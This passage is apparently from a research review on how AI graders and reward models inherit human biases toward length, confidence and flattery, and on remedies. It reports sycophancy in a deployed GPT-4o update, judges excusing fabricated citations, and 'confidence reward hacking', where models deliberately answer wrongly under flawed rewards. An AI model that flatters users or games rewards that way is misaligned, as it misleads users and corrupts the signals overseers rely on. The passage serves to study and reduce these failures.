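| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 |

Answers became 2.3 times as long over two rounds. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the win rates, which were based on GPT-4's judgments. The later models also did better when the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, but people, like GPT-4, can favour longer answers. Scores on factual recall, science and maths fell by about 3 to 4 points, while broad knowledge stayed level. The team suggests that the scores fell because its training prompts had little to do with these tests.

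The judge's agreement with human rankings improved even as the model's answers grew longer. Those rankings covered answers written by people, not the model's own increasingly long ones, so the judge could rank the human answers well and still give the model too much credit for length. Its instructions awarded points for covering the question comprehensively but reserved the last point for answers without extraneous information.

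Answers measurably grew longer, but nobody measured whether the judge's preference for length also grew, which is what people usually mean by a feedback loop. Answers can lengthen each round even if the judge never changes, because each round applies the same preference to a policy that earlier rounds have already shifted toward longer answers.

This example assumes that 30% of the first model's answers are long, that the pressure is 1 per round, and that each round penalizes movement away from the model it started with. When one answer is long and the other is short, the grader prefers the long one 70% of the time. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of a long answer by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. In the last column, the grader's preference for long answers rises to 80% in the second round and 90% in the third.

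| | Grader stays at 70% | Grader moves to 80%, then 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% |
| After round 1 | 50% | 50% |
| After round 2 | 70% | 80% |
| After round 3 | 84% | 97% |

Both columns rise, so a rising trend in the policy isn't evidence that the grader is changing. With a fixed grader, three rounds at a pressure of 1 have the same effect as one run at a pressure of 3. With a changing grader, the odds grow by a larger factor each round. At Meta, response length grew by 42% in the first round of self-grading and 64% in the second, but the second round also used more pairs (6,942 instead of 3,964). Testing each model as a judge on the same counterfactual pairs, or doing a parallel run with the first judge frozen, would settle the question.

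Other developers have used such a fixed grader. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a method in which the same reward model labels new pairs of answers from the latest policy in every round. Its developers added a length penalty to the training, which suggests they expected answers to get longer even though the grader couldn't change.

In one recent theory, compounding follows from the definition of the reward. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) takes a response's reward to be the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. Putting this into the exponential formula for the trained policy gives

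new π(y) = π(y)^(1+β) / Z

so each round raises the odds between two responses to the power 1 + β. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the plain one 60% of the time, the share at a pressure of 1 becomes 69%, then 84%, then 96%. If it starts at 40%, it falls to 31%, 16% and 4%. The model moves towards whatever it already tended to write, whether that tendency came from raters or from pretraining.

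This result applies to an idealised reward, not to Meta's judge. A long response usually has a lower total probability than a short one, because each extra word multiplies the total by a number below 1. A log-probability reward would therefore tend to favour short answers, whereas Meta's model wrote longer ones. Whether rounds of self-grading lengthen or shorten answers depends on how the model computes its grades.

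*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains a model to reason by having it compare individual reasoning steps, train on the ones it prefers, and repeat. Correctness matters more than style in reasoning, but the model still judges its own steps, so an error it can't detect in one round may enter the training pairs for the next.

Yuan and colleagues did not measure calibration. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured it in a related loop in *Beyond Accuracy*. They had two models, the older Llama 2 7B and a version of Llama 8B trained to reason, answer multiple-choice questions, then criticise and revise their answers over several rounds. Calibration error tended to rise as the models became more confident than their accuracy justified. Llama 2's accuracy also fell under simple prompting. The reasoning model's accuracy eventually improved, but its calibration remained poor.

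In most of these tests, the models' weights never changed, so the overconfidence came from rereading and revising rather than from training on AI labels. Huang and colleagues also measured confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, which can rise without any change in wording. Their result makes it plausible that overconfidence grows in self-graded training, but doesn't measure that growth.

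### The comparison still missing

None of these runs isolates how much of an AI labeler's bias was inherited from human raters. The runs at Google, Tencent, Anthropic and Meta did not vary their labelers' earlier training. None compared a policy trained on human labels with one trained on AI labels for the same prompts to see how often each hedged, flattered the user or confidently stated falsehoods. Google trained such a pair for dialogue, but reported which policy people preferred instead of these rates.

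A small labeler would make it practical to run the test described earlier, retraining the labeler on edited human ratings, and to measure how the change affects a policy trained on its labels. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), researchers train a weak model on labelled data and then use it to label a much larger set of pairs. If people supplied the first labels, researchers could train one labeler on the original ratings and another on the edited ones, then train a separate policy on each labeler's output. The difference between the policies would show how much of the raters' preference remained after both rounds of training.

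### User ratings and GPT-4o

The best-known case of sycophancy growing in a deployed model involved human ratings. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. It also believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

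The new model had done well in OpenAI's pre-release checks, including trials in which users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. People who enjoy agreement tend to prefer a model that agrees with them, so sycophancy can look like an improvement in a preference test. Google's comparison had the same weakness, but the stakes were lower.

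The episode is evidence that human ratings can push a model towards flattery. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a run with only the user ratings removed. It also does not show whether AI labels would have passed on the same preference. OpenAI did not say how much of its main reward signal came from AI graders, so they may have reduced the flattery, contributed to it, or had little effect.

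## Detecting and reducing an inherited bias

Before correcting a grader, a developer needs to know how strongly it favours a feature, whether people share that preference, and whether the preference is justified. An auditor can measure this by giving the same counterfactual pairs to people and to the grader, then comparing both sets of choices with an independent standard of which version was better.

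### Auditing a grader

Take hedging as the feature. The auditor collects 500 answers that express no doubt and writes a hedged version of each, changing as little else as possible. People choose between the two versions, and the grader does the same in both orders. Suppose people favour the unhedged version in 54% of pairs and the grader favours it in 71%, a difference of 17 percentage points. If these were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

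√(0.54 × 0.46/500 + 0.71 × 0.29/500) ≈ 0.030

and the 95% interval would run from about 11 to 23 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap.

The samples aren't independent, because people and the grader judged the same pairs. A paired calculation depends on how often they disagreed. If only the grader chose the unhedged version in 115 pairs, and only the people did in 30, the difference would still be 85 out of 500, or 17 percentage points, but the interval would narrow to about 12.5 to 21.5. The grader and the people would disagree on 145 pairs, or 29%, compared with 48% if their choices were unrelated.

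An auditor who combines raters' votes by majority can exaggerate a bias. If each rater independently picks the unhedged version 60% of the time, the majority of three raters picks it 65% of the time. Averaging the individual votes avoids this.

Unreadable verdicts can also distort an audit. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, two judges debated each pair of responses for up to three rounds, and pairing the weakest judge with a strong one raised accuracy by as much as 32 points. But when the software couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for response A, and nobody logged how often this happened. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from verdicts that became readable in later rounds. The researchers recommend reporting how many verdicts were usable, how ties were counted, and how often verdicts changed when the responses swapped places.

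Developers also need to repeat the audit when they replace the grader. Yang and colleagues compared neighbouring versions of judges 18 times, and accuracy changed reliably in only two comparisons, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. An upgrade may therefore bring new biases without making the judge more accurate.

### Why matching people is the wrong target

If people are biased, a grader that matches them perfectly is biased too. Suppose the auditor checks the 500 answers and finds that 300 are right and 200 are wrong. A reasonable standard is to prefer the unhedged version when the answer is right and the hedged version when it is wrong. The table shows how often people and the grader might each choose the unhedged version.

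| | Right answers (300) | Wrong answers (200) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| People | 58% | 48% | 54% |
| Grader | 75% | 65% | 71% |

People's choices meet the standard in 278 pairs (56%), and the grader's in 295 (59%). The grader does better despite its stronger bias because most of the answers happen to be right. Retraining it to choose exactly as people do would close the 17-point gap but make its labels slightly worse.

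The difference between the first two columns is the more useful figure. Both people and the grader choose the unhedged version only 10 points more often when the answer is right than when it is wrong, so accuracy has little effect on either's choice. A good remedy would widen that difference, even if it left the overall skew unchanged.

This standard uses hindsight, which can be unfair when applied to a single answer. A model that is right 90% of the time on some kind of question may reasonably answer without hedging and still be wrong. Auditors can allow for this by grouping questions by how often the model gets them right.

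There is no answer key for how long or technical a response should be, but an auditor could test how well people understand a topic after reading versions that differ in length or jargon. Without an outside standard like this, a bias that people and AI graders share can't be detected. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the human raters' skew as the ideal, so their reward models show no excess preference for structure. But in JudgeBiasBench, formatting reversed nearly half of one of those models' correct verdicts.

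### Warning the judge or asking it to reconsider

The simplest remedy is to warn an AI labeler about the bias in its prompt. Another is self-critique, in which the labeler gives a verdict, checks it for signs of the bias, and then decides again. Yin and colleagues tested both on three judges and seven biases. Self-critique improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The table shows how often two of the judges chose correctly when the wrong answer was longer, had invented citations or was better formatted.

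| Test and judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Length, Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Citations, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Citations, Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| Formatting, Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

Self-critique reduced length and formatting biases more than warnings did, but warnings worked better against invented citations. Claude got 106 of the 500 citation questions wrong at first. Self-critique corrected 28 of these, and a warning corrected 62. When self-critique failed, Claude's critique typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still called the original verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

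A warning adds only a few words to the prompt, while self-critique makes the model do more work on every pair. Both require the developer to know which bias to look for. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude to look for "any systematic bias", its accuracy on the length test rose from 94.0% to 94.8%, but it reached 98.6% when the critique named length. On several other biases, the general critique did about as well as the specific one.

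The tests can't detect overcorrection. In the confidence test, for example, a judge that always chose the less confident answer could score 100%, but its labels would teach a policy to hedge everything. An audit also needs pairs in which the confident answer is right, and pairs in which both answers are equally good. The researchers acknowledge that their results may not carry over to subjective tasks, where most preference labels are needed.

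Developers who have access to a judge's weights can intervene inside the model. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, gave judges answers with the same content but different surface cues, such as extra length or a claim that most reviewers liked the answer. They recorded the judge's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while reading, and found a direction v in which each cue tended to shift them. They then changed the activations h at one layer of the network:

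h′ = h + αv

A positive α made the judge score ordinary answers as if they contained the cue, and a negative α moved its scores for answers that did contain the cue back towards normal. Random changes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect.

The same directions helped predict which verdicts a cue would distort. A predictor that used them achieved an AUC of 0.82 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on three benchmarks that weren't used to fit it, compared with about 0.63 for a predictor that used only the text. Developers could use such a predictor to decide which labels people should check. But the directions differ between biases, and the seven biases studied don't include hedging. The method also uses the judge's own scores for unaltered answers as its baseline, so it can't detect a bias in those scores.

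### Why voting adds little

Judges tend to make mistakes on the same pairs, which limits how much using several of them protects against the quirks of any one. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Yang and colleagues measured how far judges depart from this independence with an error correlation, ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when all votes on a pair are right or wrong together.

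On LLMBar, the correlation ρ between repeated samples from the same judge was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Under the study's formula, a correlation of 0.7 reduces the majority's accuracy in the example from 89.6% to about 80.5%, barely better than one judge. The smallest Qwen3 model tested was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Panels that mixed judges from different developers were also less accurate than they would be if the judges erred independently.

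Correlated errors may come from a shared source of human ratings, though the experiment doesn't test this. If all the judges favour confident wording, adding more such judges makes the vote more stable but no fairer.

Independent errors are good for accuracy, but a majority vote can still amplify a bias that every judge has. If three judges each independently choose the unhedged version 71% of the time, their majority chooses it 80% of the time. Averaging their probabilities would leave the preference at 71%. Three judges also cost about three times as much as one.

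### Checking answers before comparing them

The hybrid method in HRLAIF prevents a polished wrong answer from ranking above a correct one. Li and colleagues at Tencent applied it to maths and multiple-choice questions, for which they had standard answers. ChatGPT first checked each response's final answer against the standard one. A correct response always ranked above an incorrect one, and ChatGPT compared the reasoning only when both responses in a pair were correct. Pairs of wrong responses counted as ties, so the reward model learned nothing from them.

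This raised label accuracy from 48.1% to 82.2% on multiple-choice questions and from 55.6% to 80.0% on maths. It cost ¥0.35 for each prompt with nine responses, compared with ¥0.32 for ordinary AI labelling. Human labels for the 36 pairs those nine responses form would cost about ¥227 at the quoted ¥6.3 per pair, although the paper puts the total at about ¥150.

The trained policy gave only five more satisfactory answers than the starting model (156 of 240, compared with 151), which could be chance. The hybrid run also included about 1,000 extra training prompts about harmful requests, but a separate run without them kept the gains on standard tests, which suggests that the better labels produced those gains.

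The labels for open questions, summaries and reasoning didn't change, so any preference for detail could still affect them. The method also doesn't reward a model for hedging a wrong answer instead of stating it confidently, since two wrong responses tie.

### Retraining the reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove biases from reward models with counterfactual data. They started with pairs from the Skywork training set in which neither response showed the feature the models were biased toward. GPT-4o then rewrote the losing response to add that feature, for example by making the response vaguer. They continued training the reward models on pairs of the original winner and the rewritten loser, along with ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

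On average across the five features, the miscalibration rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the absolute difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The results differed widely between features.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration rate |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| Structure | +4.7 points |

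The models already chose sycophantic responses slightly less often than people did, and structured ones equally often, so training against sycophancy and structure moved the models' choices further from people's. Another run trained against length, jargon and vagueness together. The skew for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the 33.7% for people, and the skew for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the 20.9% for people. Scores on RewardBench fell by only about 0.9%.

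This design tends to overcorrect. The feature always appears in the worse response, so the model learns to penalize it, when the aim may be for it to have no effect. Adding the feature to the better response in half of the new pairs would be a more effective way to train the model to ignore it. The team also didn't train a policy on the corrected reward models, so it's unclear how much the correction would change a policy's answers.

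For confidence, indifference isn't the goal either, because a good grader should reward confidence in right answers and doubt in wrong ones. Leng and colleagues tried to teach a reward model this distinction. They took preference pairs, attached a high and a low confidence score to each response, and trained an existing reward model with the loss

−log σ(r(better, high) − r(better, low)) − log σ(r(worse, low) − r(worse, high))

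The first term rewards high confidence on the better response, and the second rewards low confidence on the worse one. The researchers call reinforcement learning with this model PPO-M.

Their alternative, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence score from a response, obtains the reward r̂ for the rest, and compares it with a running average Δ of recent rewards. The policy then receives

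r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the average is 0.4 and an answer scores 1.0, stating 90% confidence raises the reward to 1.48, while stating 10% lowers it to 0.52. For an answer that scores 0, stating 90% gives −0.32 and stating 10% gives 0.32.

The table shows the calibration error of Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first. All three runs included prompts for a confidence score.

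| Dataset | Original reward | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |

Accuracy on SciQ and CommonsenseQA changed by less than one point. On a general test of conversation, the two corrected models scored 8.05 and 7.87 out of 10, compared with 8.00 after ordinary training. But the error on TruthfulQA remained large. On SciQ, the corrected models' confidence also separated right from wrong answers less well (0.61 for PPO-M and 0.59 for PPO-C) than after ordinary training without confidence prompts (0.65). Some of the improvement therefore came from lowering confidence in general, rather than from lowering it specifically on wrong answers.

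Neither method needs new human labels, which saves money, but both still depend on the old ones. PPO-M treats the response that raters preferred as better, even if they preferred it because it sounded certain about something false. PPO-C treats a wrong answer as good whenever the reward model scores it above average. Both methods change numerical confidence scores, so developers would still have to test whether they improve hedging in prose.

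Averaging several reward models is another common remedy. Liu, Shi and Sun describe this method and a more cautious version that subtracts a penalty from the reward when the estimate is uncertain. Both help against errors that differ between models. If all the models learned the same preference from the same raters, averaging preserves that preference, and the models' agreement can make the biased score look certain.

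### Penalising the behaviour during training

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and subtract a penalty when the policy shows the unwanted behaviour. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a policy more sycophantic. For a given prompt, it is

λ = max{0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)}

where m₁ and m₀ are the average exponential weights of responses that agree with the user's false belief and responses that correct it. Training subtracts λ from the reward of each agreeing response. The researchers prove that, of all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, the resulting one is closest to what ordinary training would have produced, as measured by KL divergence.

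The same arithmetic applies to the hedging example. Unhedged answers have a reward 0.20 higher than hedged ones, so at β = 5 their weights are 2.73 and 1. The penalty is ln(2.73)/5, or 0.20, which equals the reward gap. Subtracting it from the unhedged answers' reward makes the two rewards equal and returns the unhedged share from 54% to its original 30%. With the AI labeler's stronger preference, the penalty would be 0.85.

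When rewards vary within each group, the average gap can be a poor guide to the penalty. In the earlier example with occasional blunders, the average gap is −0.09, but the correct penalty at β = 5 is about 0.38.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This prevents agreement from increasing on average, but not on every prompt. In the earlier example, the reward for agreement is 0.6 higher than the reward for correction on 35% of prompts and 0.2 lower on the rest. Under weak pressure, a single penalty of 0.08 keeps the overall rate of agreement steady, but agreement still rises on the first group and falls on the second.

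The method requires a reliable way to detect when a response agrees with the user, and knowledge of which user beliefs are false. The detector could be an AI judge, a small trained classifier or a simple test of the policy's activations. Each will miss some cases, particularly when a response supports a belief through emphasis instead of stating agreement.

If the detector in the hedging example misses a fifth of unhedged answers, the missed answers keep their extra reward of 0.20, and the unhedged share rises to 37% at β = 5 and 49% at β = 10. These shares are still lower than the 54% and 76% without a penalty, but training increasingly favours the answers that escape detection. If the detector is an AI judge, its own biases also become part of the reward.

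Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal from the reward during best-of-N selection. Even a perfect penalty would only restore the base policy's behaviour. If that policy already flatters users or hedges too little, the bias would remain at its starting level.

### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

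A developer who can't afford human labels for every pair can collect a small number of careful ones and use them to estimate the AI labeler's error. The simplest estimator is

corrected rate = AI rate on all pairs + average of (human choice − AI choice) on the pairs with both labels

Suppose an AI labeler chooses the unhedged version in 71% of 10,000 pairs. In a random sample of 500 of these pairs, people choose it 54% of the time and the labeler 71%. The correction is therefore −17 points, which gives a corrected rate of 54%.

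The AI labels are useful only if they predict the human ones closely. With the 145 conflicts from the audit example, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 2.3 points. The 500 human labels alone give 2.2 points, so the 10,000 AI labels do not make the estimate more precise. If there were only 95 conflicts, with the same 17-point difference, the standard error would fall to about 1.9 points, which is what about 725 human labels alone would give.

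The human-labelled pairs must also be a random sample of the full set, or the estimate must adjust for how likely the developer was to choose each pair. Random sampling conflicts with active learning, in which developers save money by sending people the pairs that seem most informative. The correction can go out of date because the policy's responses change during training, and the labeler may make different errors on the new ones.

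A single correction fixes the overall rate but not the individual labels. If the labeler is accurate on easy questions and badly biased on medical ones, subtracting 17 points everywhere would make the good labels worse and undercorrect the bad ones. Training a reward model requires corrections that vary with the prompt and response, and estimating these takes more human labels.

Liu, Shi and Sun describe a method by Xia and colleagues (2026), who combine many biased AI labels with limited high-quality human data and prove that the result can recover human-aligned preferences. The method treats the human labels as correct. If people prefer false confidence, a method that recovers their preferences will recover that one too.

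Choosing better annotators may help. Liu, Shi and Sun describe models in which each annotator j has a reliability β_j:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_j × (r(A) − r(B)))

An annotator with a high β_j chooses the response with the higher reward more consistently. But this represents expertise as a lack of random error, so annotators who consistently prefer confident wording could look highly reliable. For questions of fact, it would be safer to give annotators sources and time to check the answer before they choose.

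### Rewards that don't come from preferences

For maths, code and some factual questions, a program can check the answer and assign a reward of 1 or 0. A rater's taste doesn't affect the score for a particular response, so a wrong answer earns nothing, however flattering or confident it is. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that such rewards work only for tasks with checkable outcomes, and not for qualities like tone or helpfulness. Developers therefore tend to use them alongside preference labels, which can still be biased.

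Rewarding only correct answers can also encourage guessing. A model with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1 for guessing and nothing for answering "I don't know". Training can reduce this incentive by also asking for a confidence score and rewarding its accuracy. The Brier score does this by subtracting the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

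If the Brier score is used alone, a model can get a nearly perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating almost no confidence in it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The table applies four of the reward schemes they analyse to a question the model has a 30% chance of getting right.

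| Reward | Honest attempt, 30% confidence | Deliberate error, almost no confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier score only | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.31 | 0 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 0.09 | 0 |

Under the second and third schemes, the model does better by failing on purpose. The fourth avoids this. A model with a chance p of being right that states confidence c earns, on average,

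2pc − c²

This is highest when c = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, and it earns more if that chance improves. Adding a reward for correctness isn't enough by itself because the confidence penalty can outweigh it, as in the logarithmic scheme. Tan and colleagues report that, on practical datasets, models learned to exploit some of the flawed schemes but not the sound ones.

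Calibration scores are the most direct remedy for false confidence, since they reward a model for matching its confidence to its accuracy, whatever raters prefer. But they require questions with known answers, and they train the confidence a model reports as a number. A model could learn to report "30%" when asked and still write without hedges in ordinary conversation, so developers would need to measure its confidence in both settings.

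Written rules are easier to extend to open-ended tasks. Under a rule such as "correct a false premise even if the user seems attached to it", a labeler should reward an answer that raters might dislike. The rule's effect still depends on how a model interprets it, and the people who write rules have preferences too. Anthropic's instruction to favour a "polite and friendly person", for example, may have contributed to its policy's repetitive reassurance.

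### Whether non-human feedback avoids annotators' biases

Shapira and colleagues argue that their results support using feedback from models and explicit rules to avoid inheriting annotators' biases. They reason that sycophancy comes from what people prefer, so it should disappear if people no longer supply the preferences. But removing the annotators closes only one of the five routes by which human preferences can reach a grader. The table shows which routes remain open for three kinds of feedback.

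| Route | Finished chatbot as labeler | Labeler without preference training | Program that checks answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons used for the reward model | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| The labeler's earlier preference training | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Choosing the prompt that best matches people | Open | Open | Closed |
| Written principles and rubrics | Open | Open | Mostly closed |
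| Pretraining text | Open | Open | Closed |

Scoring answers with a program that compares them with known solutions can reduce inherited bias, because the program doesn't reward an answer for agreeing with the user or sounding confident. People still decide which questions to include and what counts as correct. The model being trained also brings preferences from its earlier training, and a correctness reward won't remove those that don't affect whether answers are right.

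The suggestion has little support for AI labelers. Shapira and colleagues did not compare human and AI feedback in their experiments. The AI judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favoured sycophantic responses much more than people did, so replacing the people with the AI judges would have made the labels more sycophantic, regardless of where the judges' preference came from.

Shapira and colleagues' theory suggests a way to check a particular labeler. A developer could take prompts that contain a false belief, pair each response that agrees with the belief against one that corrects it, and measure the average log-odds of preferring the agreeing response, both for the labeler and for people. Switching to AI feedback would reduce the pressure towards sycophancy only if the labeler's average were lower than people's. Each pair needs several human votes, because a single vote gives a poor estimate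 of the odds.
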